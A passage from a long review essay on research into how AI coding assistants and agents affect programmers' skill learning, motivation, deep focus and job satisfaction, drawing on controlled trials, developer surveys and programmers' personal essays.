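Everybody then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. (The paper gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, almost the same as in the students' recall. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster overall, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

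Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly everyone who had the assistant into six patterns:

| Pattern | What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
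| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas, wrote and fixed the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Code, then questions | Had the AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The bottom three ways of working preserved learning. The people with the best scores let the AI write the code, as the delegators did, then spent a few more minutes asking about it. If that result held up, it would be good news for supervised AI coding, because it would mean that people can understand code they didn't write. But it rests on two people, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked follow-up questions may already have been more curious or quicker to learn.

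In the AI group, nine participants pasted in the AI's code and nine others typed it out by hand. The typists took about as long as people with no AI, but scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted. This result is awkward for people who think the value lies in the writing itself.

Errors seem to have taught people more than typing did. The typical person without the assistant ran into three errors, against one in the AI group, and more of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. The volunteer learned from the hour with the `>=` in the same way. On the quiz, the AI group was furthest behind on the debugging questions. That is a concern for employers who want people to supervise agents, since finding mistakes in somebody else's code is a large part of that job.

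Shen and Tamkin's trial leaves open whether thinking for oneself causes the learning, because participants picked their own patterns of AI use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to an answer by deducting points for help. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle phase, some could click a button that revealed where one object belonged, and lost either a small or a slightly larger fraction of a point each time. Between the opening and closing phases, people who had no help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66, and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help displaces practice, but the difference between the smaller-deduction and no-help groups passes only a lenient statistical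 test. In the researchers' model of individual learning, the number of requests didn't predict how much a person improved. The share of time spent working alone before asking did, but people chose that time themselves.

These results look more negative than the research as a whole. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 learners from middle school to university. On average, learners who had AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain.

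The studies' results differ far more than chance would explain. Maier and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effect between settings at 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5. If that is right, the effect in a new classroom could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about one unit to a gain of more than one. The loss of 0.74 among the Trio learners falls within that range. So the average doesn't contradict Shen and Tamkin's result, but it gives a teacher little guidance.

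The studies' results differ partly because three of the ten let the AI group keep using AI in the exam, which made a significant difference. An exam with AI tests what a student can produce with help, which may be what an employer wants to know, but it is a poor measure of what she has learned. The lessons also differed. A student in a programming course may use AI for weeks to get explanations of things she didn't understand in class, whereas Shen and Tamkin told people to finish a single task as fast as they could.

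How the tool gives help also matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews a trial in high school mathematics in which an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% in exams taken without AI. A tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. But hints don't always work. One of Bergh and Vassar's students asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and not to give solutions, got circular and contradictory advice, and ran out of time on the second task.

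### Motivation after AI help

People may also find work less interesting after getting help with it. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office writing, such as a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some wrote one piece with ChatGPT and the next alone, while others had no AI for either.

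ChatGPT improved the piece people used it for, but not the next one, which they did without it. When they moved to the second task, they reported an 11% drop in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work itself, and a 20% rise in boredom (Fortune, 2025). They also felt more in control without the AI (Dataconomy, 2025). Ownership theory would predict the greater sense of control, but it doesn't explain why they were also more bored.

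Working with ChatGPT may have reduced people's interest, or writing alone may only have felt slow by comparison. If the comparison is the cause, someone who uses AI for everything never notices the effect. It instead hurts people who alternate, such as a programmer who uses agents at work and codes by hand at weekends to keep her skills up.

None of these tasks involved code, and office writing is a poor substitute for it, because few people write performance reviews for fun and programmers can see their program run or fail. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, both groups rated their enjoyment of the Trio tasks highly. Only a quarter of the participants left written comments. Among them, people without the assistant called the tasks fun, while some of those with it said they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention.

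The stage at which the AI takes over may also matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writing with AI, concludes that a passive role in the early creative stages can leave people less satisfied and make their work worse, and that stronger writers may suffer more. In software, the equivalent of those early stages is deciding, for example, that each drill needs its own entry. A volunteer who makes that decision and lets an agent write the forms may avoid most of these losses.

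### Brain recordings of people using an agent

Almost all of these experiments used a chat window. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent, and measured motivation from brain activity instead of asking participants about it. Eleven students with development experience each worked for two 20-minute sessions wearing an EEG headset, which records electrical activity through the scalp. In one session they used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions and suggests code for the user to apply. In the other they used Cursor's agent, which edits the files itself. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf in the other, and the tool for each project was assigned at random.

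Schutz and colleagues measured motivation by comparing alpha waves, a slow rhythm that weakens as the brain underneath becomes more active, on the two sides of the forehead:

asymmetry = ln(alpha power on the right) − ln(alpha power on the left)

A positive value means the left side is more active, which psychologists associate with wanting to approach something, and a negative value suggests wanting to withdraw. On students' own projects, the median was 0.38 for those using the chat assistant and −0.04, close to neutral, for those using the agent. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy". They also measured mental load by the ratio of slower waves at the front of the head to alpha waves further back. The median load was higher with the agent than with the chat assistant, at 0.94 against 0.67 on students' own projects and 0.49 against 0.25 on the golf application.

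The finding about people's own projects compares only three students who used the agent with six others who used the chat assistant. Five students used the agent on their own code, but the headset failed to record a usable signal in two of those sessions. The medians come from thousands of two-second recordings, but more recordings per student don't make up for having so few students. The load figures also depended on the project at least as much as on the tool. The six students who used the chat assistant on their own code had a lower load when they used the agent on the golf application.

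Even if the readings are right, they don't clearly show indifference to the outcome. Waiting for an agent and then testing a button is calmer than editing code, and a calm person can still care a lot whether the button works. Everyone in the study used AI, so it can't show whether either tool made students more or less engaged than coding by hand.

The screen recordings are more convincing, because every student contributed to both sides of the comparison. When working on their own projects, students read code after 73% of their prompts to the chat assistant and 29% of their prompts to the agent. On the golf application, the figures were 62% and 34%. With the agent, students mostly tried out the running program and described the changes they wanted. Schutz and colleagues had asked them to let the agent make the changes but hadn't told them to stop reading. That makes vibe coding look more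 like something people drift into once an agent is doing the editing than a decision.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

In early 2025 the research organization METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The trial was unusual because the developers supplied real tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

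Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. More developers declined to take part this time because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they weren't willing to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger, since the people and tasks likely to gain most were missing from the study.

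Shen and Tamkin saw a cruder form of the same reluctance in their pilot studies. Among participants told to work without AI, 35% used it anyway in the first pilot, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. These participants were crowd workers who wanted to finish a paid job, so their cheating may show little beyond impatience. METR's developers, by contrast, had a median of ten years' experience and were working on projects they had chosen.

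METR attributes the refusals mainly to how much faster developers expect to be with AI, and partly to its own decision to cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. At $50 an hour, METR would have paid $1,000 for the slow version and $100 for the fast one, so an extra $900 was not enough to make this developer want 18 more hours of hand-coding. This is evidence that the developer did not place a very high value on the coding itself, but it is compatible with a modest one, because an experienced programmer can often earn well over $50 an hour elsewhere and this one had other work waiting on the project.

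Another developer compared going back to the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Like the office workers' boredom with their second email, the comparison suggests that using AI changes what people are willing to put up with. Speed isn't the only attraction, since a developer from the original trial hesitated to return simply because "I really like using AI!" Preferences like these are good evidence of how people want to spend a working day, but weaker evidence of what is good for them, because people can prefer an easier option even when the harder one would benefit them.

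### Beyond the half-hour task

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, but skill takes years to build. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled learning studies mostly sample people who are still acquiring a skill and don't observe their later work in the field, while records of AI use at work cover mostly skilled people and don't show who is learning what. The paper counts people as learners whenever the subject is new to them, so a programmer with ten years' experience is a learner when she opens an unfamiliar library. On that view, the Trio result applies to professionals more often than the word "novice" suggests, but not to the much larger part of their work that uses what they already know.

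Yao's own data cover a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed markedly stronger signs after the release of ChatGPT gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6% of the average gain. He found no clear loss among users who had also qualified for the top in-person contests, which ban AI. Recent entrants to one of those contests scored somewhat better if their practice had shifted towards the AI pattern.

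Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more and screen out those who use it to practise less. This fits the split between Shen and Tamkin's question-askers and delegators, but he can't rule out other explanations, since nobody assigned the users to practise with AI. He also reviews a three-month experiment that assigned AI to some patent lawyers. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI beat the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly.

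The experimenters' choice of problems also limits the results. Nobody in the trials needed a Trio timer or would use the C functions again, but the volunteer will keep using her tracker. If an agent writes it and it shows the long ladder as late on the wrong day, a member will complain, and she will have to find out what the rule is. A quiz straight after the first version wouldn't measure what she learns in the following months, or show that she never knew how the tracker worked, which she may discover only when she has to change something a year later. Assigned problems also leave out the choice of what to make, the part of the work that agents have left most firmly with people.

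The experiments also used older models. GPT-4o was already old when Shen and Tamkin published, and ChatGPT-4.5 was older than what most of Bergh and Vassar's readers were using. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than their chat assistant did, because an agent requires even less of the person. That is plausible for learning, and Schutz and colleagues' screen recordings support it. But a stronger model can also give better explanations to people who ask for them, and the high scorers differed from the low scorers in asking for them.

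Feeling that a program is one's own is different from having done something worthwhile, and more time and newer models would not change that. Bergh and Vassar recommend that AI tools for students require them to contribute, partly to protect their sense of ownership. Requiring a contribution is sensible, but the sense of ownership is a risky goal. A tool that made students type out ChatGPT's answer by hand might well raise their scores on the ownership questionnaire, much as assembling a box raised people's bids for it. But the programmers who copied out the AI's Trio code by hand knew no more about Trio than those who pasted it.

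## What surveys of programmers found

Unlike most of the experiments, surveys can reach people who have programmed with AI for a year or more on their own work. But surveys record only what people report about themselves, and only from those who choose to answer.

### Less focus and less control

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 programmers who use AI to rate 26 statements about what they do and experience, such as "I refactor and restructure existing code". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everyone rated each statement twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Thirty-three of the 48 were software engineers, and the rest were students, researchers and teachers. The table gives eleven of the statements in shortened form.

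| Statement | Average without AI | Average with AI | People rating it lower / the same / higher with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | 34 / 11 / 3 |
| I enter a deep focus in which time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 | 26 / 18 / 4 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 | 29 / 16 / 3 |
| I control the code's design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 | 30 / 15 / 3 |
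| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26 / 19 / 3 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is for | 2.85 | 3.73 | 5 / 16 / 27 |
| I break a large problem into parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 | 21 / 21 / 6 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 | 5 / 25 / 18 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 | 16 / 12 / 20 |
| I refactor existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 | 11 / 20 / 17 |
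| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 | 14 / 23 / 11 |

Twelve of the 26 differences, including those in the first eight rows, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of them are not losses. A programmer who can ask an AI how a library works has little reason to search a forum, and few people will miss running a program one line at a time in a debugger. Critics of AI coding are more concerned about deep focus and control over the design, but 22 of the 48 respondents reported at least as much deep focus with AI as without it.

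Mali and colleagues think focus suffers because an AI tool may take anywhere from seconds to hours, and the programmer meanwhile waits or does another task. The rise in task switching is consistent with this explanation. By contrast, when the tool library's volunteer spent an hour looking for the `>=`, she had nothing to do but think about due dates.

Average ratings for writing, refactoring and fixing code hardly changed when people used AI. For fixing bugs, Mali and colleagues could rule out a change of more than half a point. The average for writing large blocks of code hides disagreement, since 16 people agreed with the statement less when using AI, 20 agreed with it more, and 12 gave the same rating. The statement begins "I write", and a programmer who regards an agent's code as her own writing will answer it differently from one who doesn't. Mali and colleagues also didn't define "programming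 with AI", so some people may have pictured an editor that completes their lines and others an agent that writes whole files.

### Newcomers and veterans

The 34 participants with at least five years' experience reported a bigger difference between programming with and without AI than the 14 with less. Mali and colleagues averaged each person's 26 differences, after reversing the scale for the five negative statements so that a fall always means a less favourable rating. The average was 0.64 lower with AI in the more experienced group and 0.10 lower in the other, which in a group of 14 is indistinguishable from no change. They chose the five-year line after collecting the data, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The eight people with more than 15 years' experience had the largest fall, 0.92, and the three with less than two years rated programming more favourably with AI.

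This average gives every statement equal weight, so half a point less debugging counts as much as half a point less deep focus. It measures how different programming with AI seems to people better than it measures how much worse they find it. The gap between the groups also has two parts:

(3.84 − 3.20) − (3.56 − 3.46) = 0.54

Veterans rated programming without AI 3.84 on average and programming with AI 3.20, while newcomers rated them 3.56 and 3.46. The gap between the two ratings is therefore larger for veterans, and about half of that difference comes from how the two groups see programming without AI.

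Newcomers may have lost something without noticing, since 12 of the 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less and so have little to compare AI-assisted programming with. Or they may never have formed the habits that veterans miss. Becoming absorbed in code takes some fluency, and a beginner working alone may well get stuck instead. The newcomers' lower rating for unaided programming fits the second explanation. So does their rating for finding and fixing bugs, which was half a point higher with AI, presumably because AI helps them fix bugs they couldn't have fixed alone.

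The difference matters to a newcomer. If she can already focus deeply and AI keeps her from doing so, she could regain that focus by putting the AI aside for a weekend. If deep focus comes only after years of practice, the weekend would mostly be frustrating. In that case, relying on AI could keep her from becoming the programmer she might have been by 2031, and a questionnaire about her present work can't measure that loss.

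The experiments suggest that newcomers notice some of the difference AI makes. Bergh and Vassar's students were mostly beginners, and those who had ChatGPT claimed much less of the code as their own. But Shen and Tamkin found that people at every level of experience learned more without AI, so a newcomer who reports no change may still be learning less. Neither team measured deep focus.

Some of the gap between veterans and newcomers may come from attitudes that veterans had before they used AI, rather than from AI's effect on their work. Mali and colleagues separately analysed the answers of nine people who had never programmed with AI. On average, these nine rated programming without AI at 3.76, the same as the users did, but they rated programming with AI at 2.50, compared with the users' 3.27. They expected to write far less original code and fix far fewer bugs with AI, but the users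 didn't report these changes. The four veterans among the nine expected an average fall of 1.88, and the five newcomers expected a fall of 0.78. Nine people are too few to prove anything, but the veterans were gloomier than the newcomers even though none of them had tried AI.

Veterans are also the people who stayed in programming, since anyone who disliked hand-coding in 2010 has had time to change careers. Today's newcomers still include people who will leave. Mali and colleagues' finding is therefore reasonable evidence that veterans feel the change more, but weak evidence about what newcomers are missing. Researchers would need to follow the same newcomers for several years, with and without AI, to learn what they are missing.

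### More productive and less absorbed

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed the same people, though only for six months. They sent professional software engineers a questionnaire in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both. The engineers rated how AI assistants had affected their productivity, flow (working with concentration and without interruptions), cognitive load (the mental effort the work takes) and feedback loops (how quickly and effectively they get feedback and act on it).

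Both times, 84% said that AI had made them more productive. Over the same six months, the share who thought AI had worsened at least one of the three aspects rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to about 25. By April 2025, about three-quarters of these dissatisfied engineers complained about flow. One reported "less 'in the zone' time" because they switched to other things while the AI produced code. None of the engineers who were dissatisfied in October rated all three aspects as improved in April.

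The averages moved less. On a scale where 3 means no change, flow fell from 3.54 to 3.36 and cognitive load from 3.74 to 3.60, and chance could explain both falls. Feedback loops improved significantly. So in April 2025 the engineers still thought, on average, that AI helped their flow a little. A year later, by contrast, Mali and colleagues found a drop of more than a point in deep focus. The tools had changed in between. Vella and Blincoe's participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and agents that work unattended for long stretches became common only afterwards. The questions also differed, since a person can concentrate without interruption and still not lose track of time.

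Vella and Blincoe call their result a "productivity-experience paradox", because earlier research had found that programmers with a better experience at work are also more productive. People in many jobs get more done in ways they like less, so it may not be much of a paradox. In October 2024, the correlation between engineers' self-reported flow and self-reported productivity was 0.49. By April 2025 it had fallen to 0.20.

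The engineers' own accounts of their time help to explain this. By the second questionnaire, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Hardly any of the freed time seemed to go into reviewing, as their answers about reviewing time were only slightly above neutral. Vella and Blincoe suspect that engineers don't count their new work as reviewing. They propose calling it "supervisory engineering work", which consists of telling the AI what to do, judging its output and correcting it. They compare it with research on automated factories and vehicles, in which Lisanne Bainbridge described monitoring a machine as "very boring but very responsible". They think supervising an AI is more active, because the engineer decides with each request what to hand over.

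The 84% should be treated with caution. Vella and Blincoe point out that the developers in METR's first trial estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. If people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, they may also misjudge how absorbed they were last autumn. People remember striking and recent events more easily, and their idea of what counts as frustrating can shift over six months.

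The survey also covered only people who were using AI at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 engineers had tried an assistant and 30 had given it up because it didn't help them. If 84% of the remaining 70 say it made them more productive, that is about 59 of the original 100. Vella and Blincoe make the same point and ask readers to treat the figure as 84% of continuing users. The bias may since have reversed. Most professionals now use coding agents every week, and some surely do so because a manager insists. A 2026 survey of AI users therefore includes people who would have stopped if they could, while those surveyed in 2024 were mostly voluntary users. This change alone can lower average opinion.

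### What programmers would rather keep

JetBrains' *Software Developers on AI* (2025) describes two surveys about which parts of the work programmers enjoy and which they would hand over to AI. More than 17,000 developers answered the first, in 2023. Nearly 80% picked writing code as one of their most time-consuming activities, and half picked understanding code. Respondents enjoyed these two activities more than writing tests, writing documentation or searching through existing code, and were less willing to delegate them. JetBrains had asked them to imagine an AI that performed as well as a person, so doubts about the quality of the AI's work can't easily explain the answers.

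In the second survey, Agnia Sergeyuk and colleagues at JetBrains put similar questions to 481 programmers, almost half of whom had more than ten years' experience. The programmers least enjoyed writing tests and documentation, and most wanted to hand over those tasks. They most enjoyed implementing new features, and were least willing to give that up. Mali and colleagues report that for all five activities in the survey, people who enjoyed the activity more were less willing to delegate it, and that the link was statistically significant for four.

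These developers wanted to keep the activity that took them longest. If they wrote programs only to have them, they would hand that activity over first, so their answer is some of the best survey evidence that they value the work apart from the result. A less flattering explanation is that people enjoy what they are good at, which is also where they need the least help. JetBrains sells AI assistants, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate developers' reluctance to let AI write their code.

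Yet programmers have since handed much of this work to AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which summarizes the programming question-and-answer site's yearly survey, reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know. Some may have changed their minds once they tried it, like the METR developers who no longer wanted to work without AI. Others had targets to meet. It is also possible that, when implementing a feature, people mainly enjoyed deciding how it should work and still do that part themselves.

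Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, offer some support for the last possibility. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They then sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy:

1. The AI plays no part.
2. The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
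3. The AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. The AI decides and acts by itself.

Supervised AI coding is at level 3, and vibe coding is at level 4 or beyond. Most of the developers were willing to let AI produce work under their oversight. They would accept the least AI autonomy in design, in work with other people, and in tasks they saw as central to who they are. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy.

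Choudhuri and colleagues looked separately at the move from level 2 to level 3, where the AI starts producing the work, and the move from level 3 to level 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let the AI produce the work. Those who identified with a task, which in this study includes enjoying it for its own sake, were less likely to let the AI make the decisions. If the volunteer is attached to her tracker, she might happily let an agent write the reminder code but want to decide herself whether members get a reminder the day before a tool is due or the day after. This fits the idea that makers exercise agency more by making choices than by typing code.

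Developers were also more willing to let AI make the decisions in tasks they found mentally demanding. This is a problem for the view that difficulty is what makes programming worthwhile, since people seem keen to avoid it. Mali and colleagues also cite research with mixed results. In a survey of more than 2,000 developers, being stuck on a problem was among the most common causes of unhappiness, but developers in another study found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general. Both could be true of the same bug. The volunteer who spent an hour on the `>=` could have reported unhappiness before she found it and satisfaction afterwards.

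The Microsoft survey has limits too. Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses, and dropped 412 because the written answers had no real content. People without much of an opinion about AI are therefore largely missing. Microsoft also sells GitHub Copilot, and two of the five researchers work there. The developers were describing what they would accept in the next few years, which may predict their behavior as poorly as the 2023 answers did.

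### Happiness at work

The largest surveys cover programmers' whole jobs, of which programming is only one part. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 18,876 who answered the question about job satisfaction, 22% said they were happy at work, 33% said they were not, and 45% chose "complacent", a word that can mean contented or resigned. On a separate question, 62% were favourable towards using AI tools. The figure was 71% among people who use AI every day, though people who like a tool are also more likely to use it daily.

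The two questions have not moved together. The table combines figures from several years of the survey.

| Year | Favourable towards AI tools | Happy at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 77% | not available |
| 2024 | 72% | 20% |
| 2025 | 60% | 24% |
| 2026 | 62% | 22% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures for AI tools come from Uspenski, in *80% of developers are unhappy*, and the 2025 figure comes from Vella and Blincoe. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives the share of happy developers in 2024 and 2025. (The 80% in Uspenski's title includes complacent developers. By that method, 78% were unhappy in 2026.) Between 2024 and 2025, developers became much less favourable towards AI and slightly happier at work. The next year they became slightly more favourable and slightly less happy. Over these years agents came to write a large share of the code, but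 the share of happy developers stayed between a fifth and a quarter. If the loss of hand-coding were making many programmers miserable, that share should have fallen, unless something else was making them happier.

These comparisons are rough, because different people answer each year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed some questions in 2026 and stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession. The number of responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024 to about 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. In 2026, 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions now that they can ask an AI. People who stop visiting are less likely to see the invitation, so the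 survey may well under-represent those who rely on AI most. Stack Overflow also has conflicting interests in AI, because it loses visitors to AI and sells its archive of answers to the firms that build it.

Answers to a question about happiness at work depend on the whole job, not just the coding. According to Stack Overflow's summary of the results, programmers found jobs easily before 2020, and many now spend months looking. A programmer whose employer has laid off half her team, frozen her pay and raised her targets will probably say she is unhappy, even if she still writes every line by hand. AI may have contributed to all three, but none of them shows that instructing an agent is less rewarding than coding. Another programmer might enjoy coding less than she used to and still say she is happy because she has just had a raise.

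In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 10.5% of respondents said their organization consisted only of themselves, up from 3.9% the year before. Stack Overflow presents this as developers finding freedom in self-employment, perhaps with AI agents as their staff. But its summary also says that the share who described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed was about the same as before, which makes the increase hard to interpret. Some of the additional respondents may be thriving, and others may have chosen that answer after losing a job.

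Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking directly how AI affects satisfaction, but the wording then matters a great deal. An early example is *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024), in which 95% of 40 developers, mostly from Singapore's government technology agency, agreed that tools such as GitHub Copilot let them focus on more satisfying work. Their main reasons were that the tools completed lines of code and took over repetitive tasks such as writing tests. This matches what JetBrains' respondents said they wanted to hand over, and the tools of 2024 did little else. The wording also makes agreement easy, because developers could agree even if they had lost some satisfying work.

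An average can also hide two groups whose experiences differ. For *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed people in all kinds of technology jobs. About half felt amplified by AI, and more capable, confident and excited than at any time in their careers. The other half felt shaken and less sure of their value. Segal and Rachitsky publish a newsletter of career advice, whose readers probably worry about their careers more than most people, so the even split may not hold elsewhere. But a split of some kind would explain why Mali and colleagues found programmers divided over whether they write more or less code with AI, and why more than a quarter of Vella and Blincoe's engineers raised their rating for flow over six months while about a third lowered it.

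## What programmers say in interviews and essays, and do at work

A survey can show that programmers report less deep focus with AI, but not what an individual programmer misses. Programmers' own essays are much better for learning that, but they are poor evidence of how common a feeling is. Researchers who interview programmers can choose whom to ask, and researchers who watch programmers work or examine the files they produce can check some of what the programmers say.

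### What the essayists miss and enjoy

In *A Joy That is Being Lost*, Dave Griffith describes falling in love with programming in 1977, at 12, when his father, an algebra teacher, borrowed the school's Apple II for the summer. He loved how precise he had to be. One wrong character could break everything, and both the fault and the fix were always his. Later, when a difficult piece of code finally ran, it felt like "the click of a lock you'd been picking blind". Now he tells an agent in English what he wants and gets correct code, but he writes that he gets "the result without the click".

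Griffith thinks agents already produce better software than people do alone. He wouldn't go back, and he had Claude help edit the essay. In his view, engineering survived every earlier step away from the machine. When programmers stopped assigning registers by hand, for example, they found new puzzles that absorbed them just as much. If English is simply the next programming language, as some argue, he should have found new puzzles there too, but he hasn't. One commenter, who is about the same age and also started on an Apple II, still gets the click, but now from working out how whole systems fit together.

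Gergely Orosz, a former Uber and Microsoft engineer, mixes two complaints in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*. One is that he spent years learning a difficult skill that was valuable and easy to demonstrate, and AI is suddenly taking that value away. This loss is partly about the skill's scarcity, so he would feel it even if he had never enjoyed coding. The other is that some of his best memories are of being "in the zone", holding several ideas in his head while he typed them out. He wonders whether the zone will move to higher-level problems, as it seems to have for Griffith's commenter.

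Dave Thomas, blogging as pragdave in *Castles In The Air*, expected to feel the same grief. He has written code almost every day for 50 years, and he first understood why he liked it at college, when he read Brooks's account of the joys of programming. He thought AI would do all the fun parts and leave him to debug its mistakes. Instead he is having more fun than he has had in a while. In 2016 he started a tool for drawing animated diagrams, lost interest, and eventually could no longer get it to build. Claude got it running in 30 minutes, and he and Claude have since rewritten it three times in different ways, which he says he wouldn't do on his own any more. The thrill for him comes from planning something in the abstract and watching it slowly become real, and never came from the editing or the language.

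In *The Joy of Programming*, Brian Rinaldi (2026) writes that AI has made it easier to enjoy having an idea and building it, but has almost ended his enjoyment of solving hard problems. He enjoyed both in 1996, when he built an online grade book for the woman he later married. Within months it had thousands of users, and one hard problem was working out how the program could handle any teacher's system of weighting grades. With AI, he recently built a video game for a conference booth that he would once have lacked the time and skill to attempt. But the agent now solves the hard problems in minutes. He could still solve them himself, but he no longer sees why he should.

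Some of Rinaldi's projects still take a lot of research and many rounds with the agent, work he calls "effortful but ultimately empty". Hurka's account fits this complaint better than Bradford's. On Hurka's account, an achievement gains value from the smaller goals a person reaches on the way, so if the agent reaches most of them, Rinaldi can work hard and still achieve less. Bradford thinks difficulty is good because it takes will, which implies that Rinaldi's effort gives the work some value whatever he feels. Rinaldi adds in a postscript that he feels the loss more than the gain, as people generally do, a bias known as loss aversion.

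Jarett Malouf (2026), in *Stack Underflow*, worries more about competence than joy. He is an engineer at a large technology company and has been coding for more than a decade. When a colleague messages him a question, he pastes the conversation into his agent, and in meetings he sometimes types people's questions into it as they ask them. He compares his job to that of "a stenographer and a puppet". Then he took a coding test, half for fun. The problem was simple and he could have taught the solution, but he couldn't write the code and gave up.

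This was one man taking one test, and a week's practice might have brought the skill back. But it does show that someone can lose the ability to write a solution fluently while still knowing how it works, as Malouf did. Whether that matters depends on whether people need the fluency to catch an agent's mistakes, the question that worries him most.

### Loving the process or loving the result

People often explain these differences by saying that programmers who love the process lose when AI writes the code, and those who love the result gain. Ben Nadel, in *Programming As A Hobby In The Age Of AI*, seems to be almost purely in the first group. None of coding feels like grunt work to him, because every line is a choice and teaches him something. He even enjoys writing something too clever and then regretting it for days. His evening experiments used to make him better at his job, but he thinks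 they no longer do now that AI writes the code at work. He has decided to treat hand-coding as a hobby, like gardening.

In the comments under his essay, Nadel says he loses interest in a project when he realizes he could generate it quickly. So he must have wanted to build it more than he wanted to have it. Another commenter, who has also been coding for decades, disagrees with him about grunt work. After building the same basic components over and over, that commenter is now delighted to plan a product, see it built and move on to the next.

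These two fit the explanation, but the others don't. Griffith wants the result and gets a better one than before, but still feels a loss. Thomas also loves a process, that of planning something and watching it take shape, and he gains because the agent left him that part of the work. Rinaldi belongs on both sides.

The explanation is also hard to disprove, because if a programmer turns out to like agents, one can always say that she must have loved the result all along. To test it, researchers would have to ask programmers, before they start using agents, what they love about the work, and then see who is happy afterwards. The surveys in the previous section didn't do that. Even then, the answers might be unreliable, because people may not know which part they love until they lose it. Thomas had 50 years of experience and still predicted his own reaction wrongly.

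Programmers can lose their jobs as well as their satisfaction. Anil Dash (2026), in *coders after ai*, divides coders into those who took up programming as a stable job and those who, like him, started as children and still do it on nights and weekends. He expects both groups to suffer. The first group writes much of the world's standard business code, which AI can now produce in huge quantities, and he thinks their bosses will cut their jobs ruthlessly. A programmer in that group might lose the most, even without loving the process or the result.

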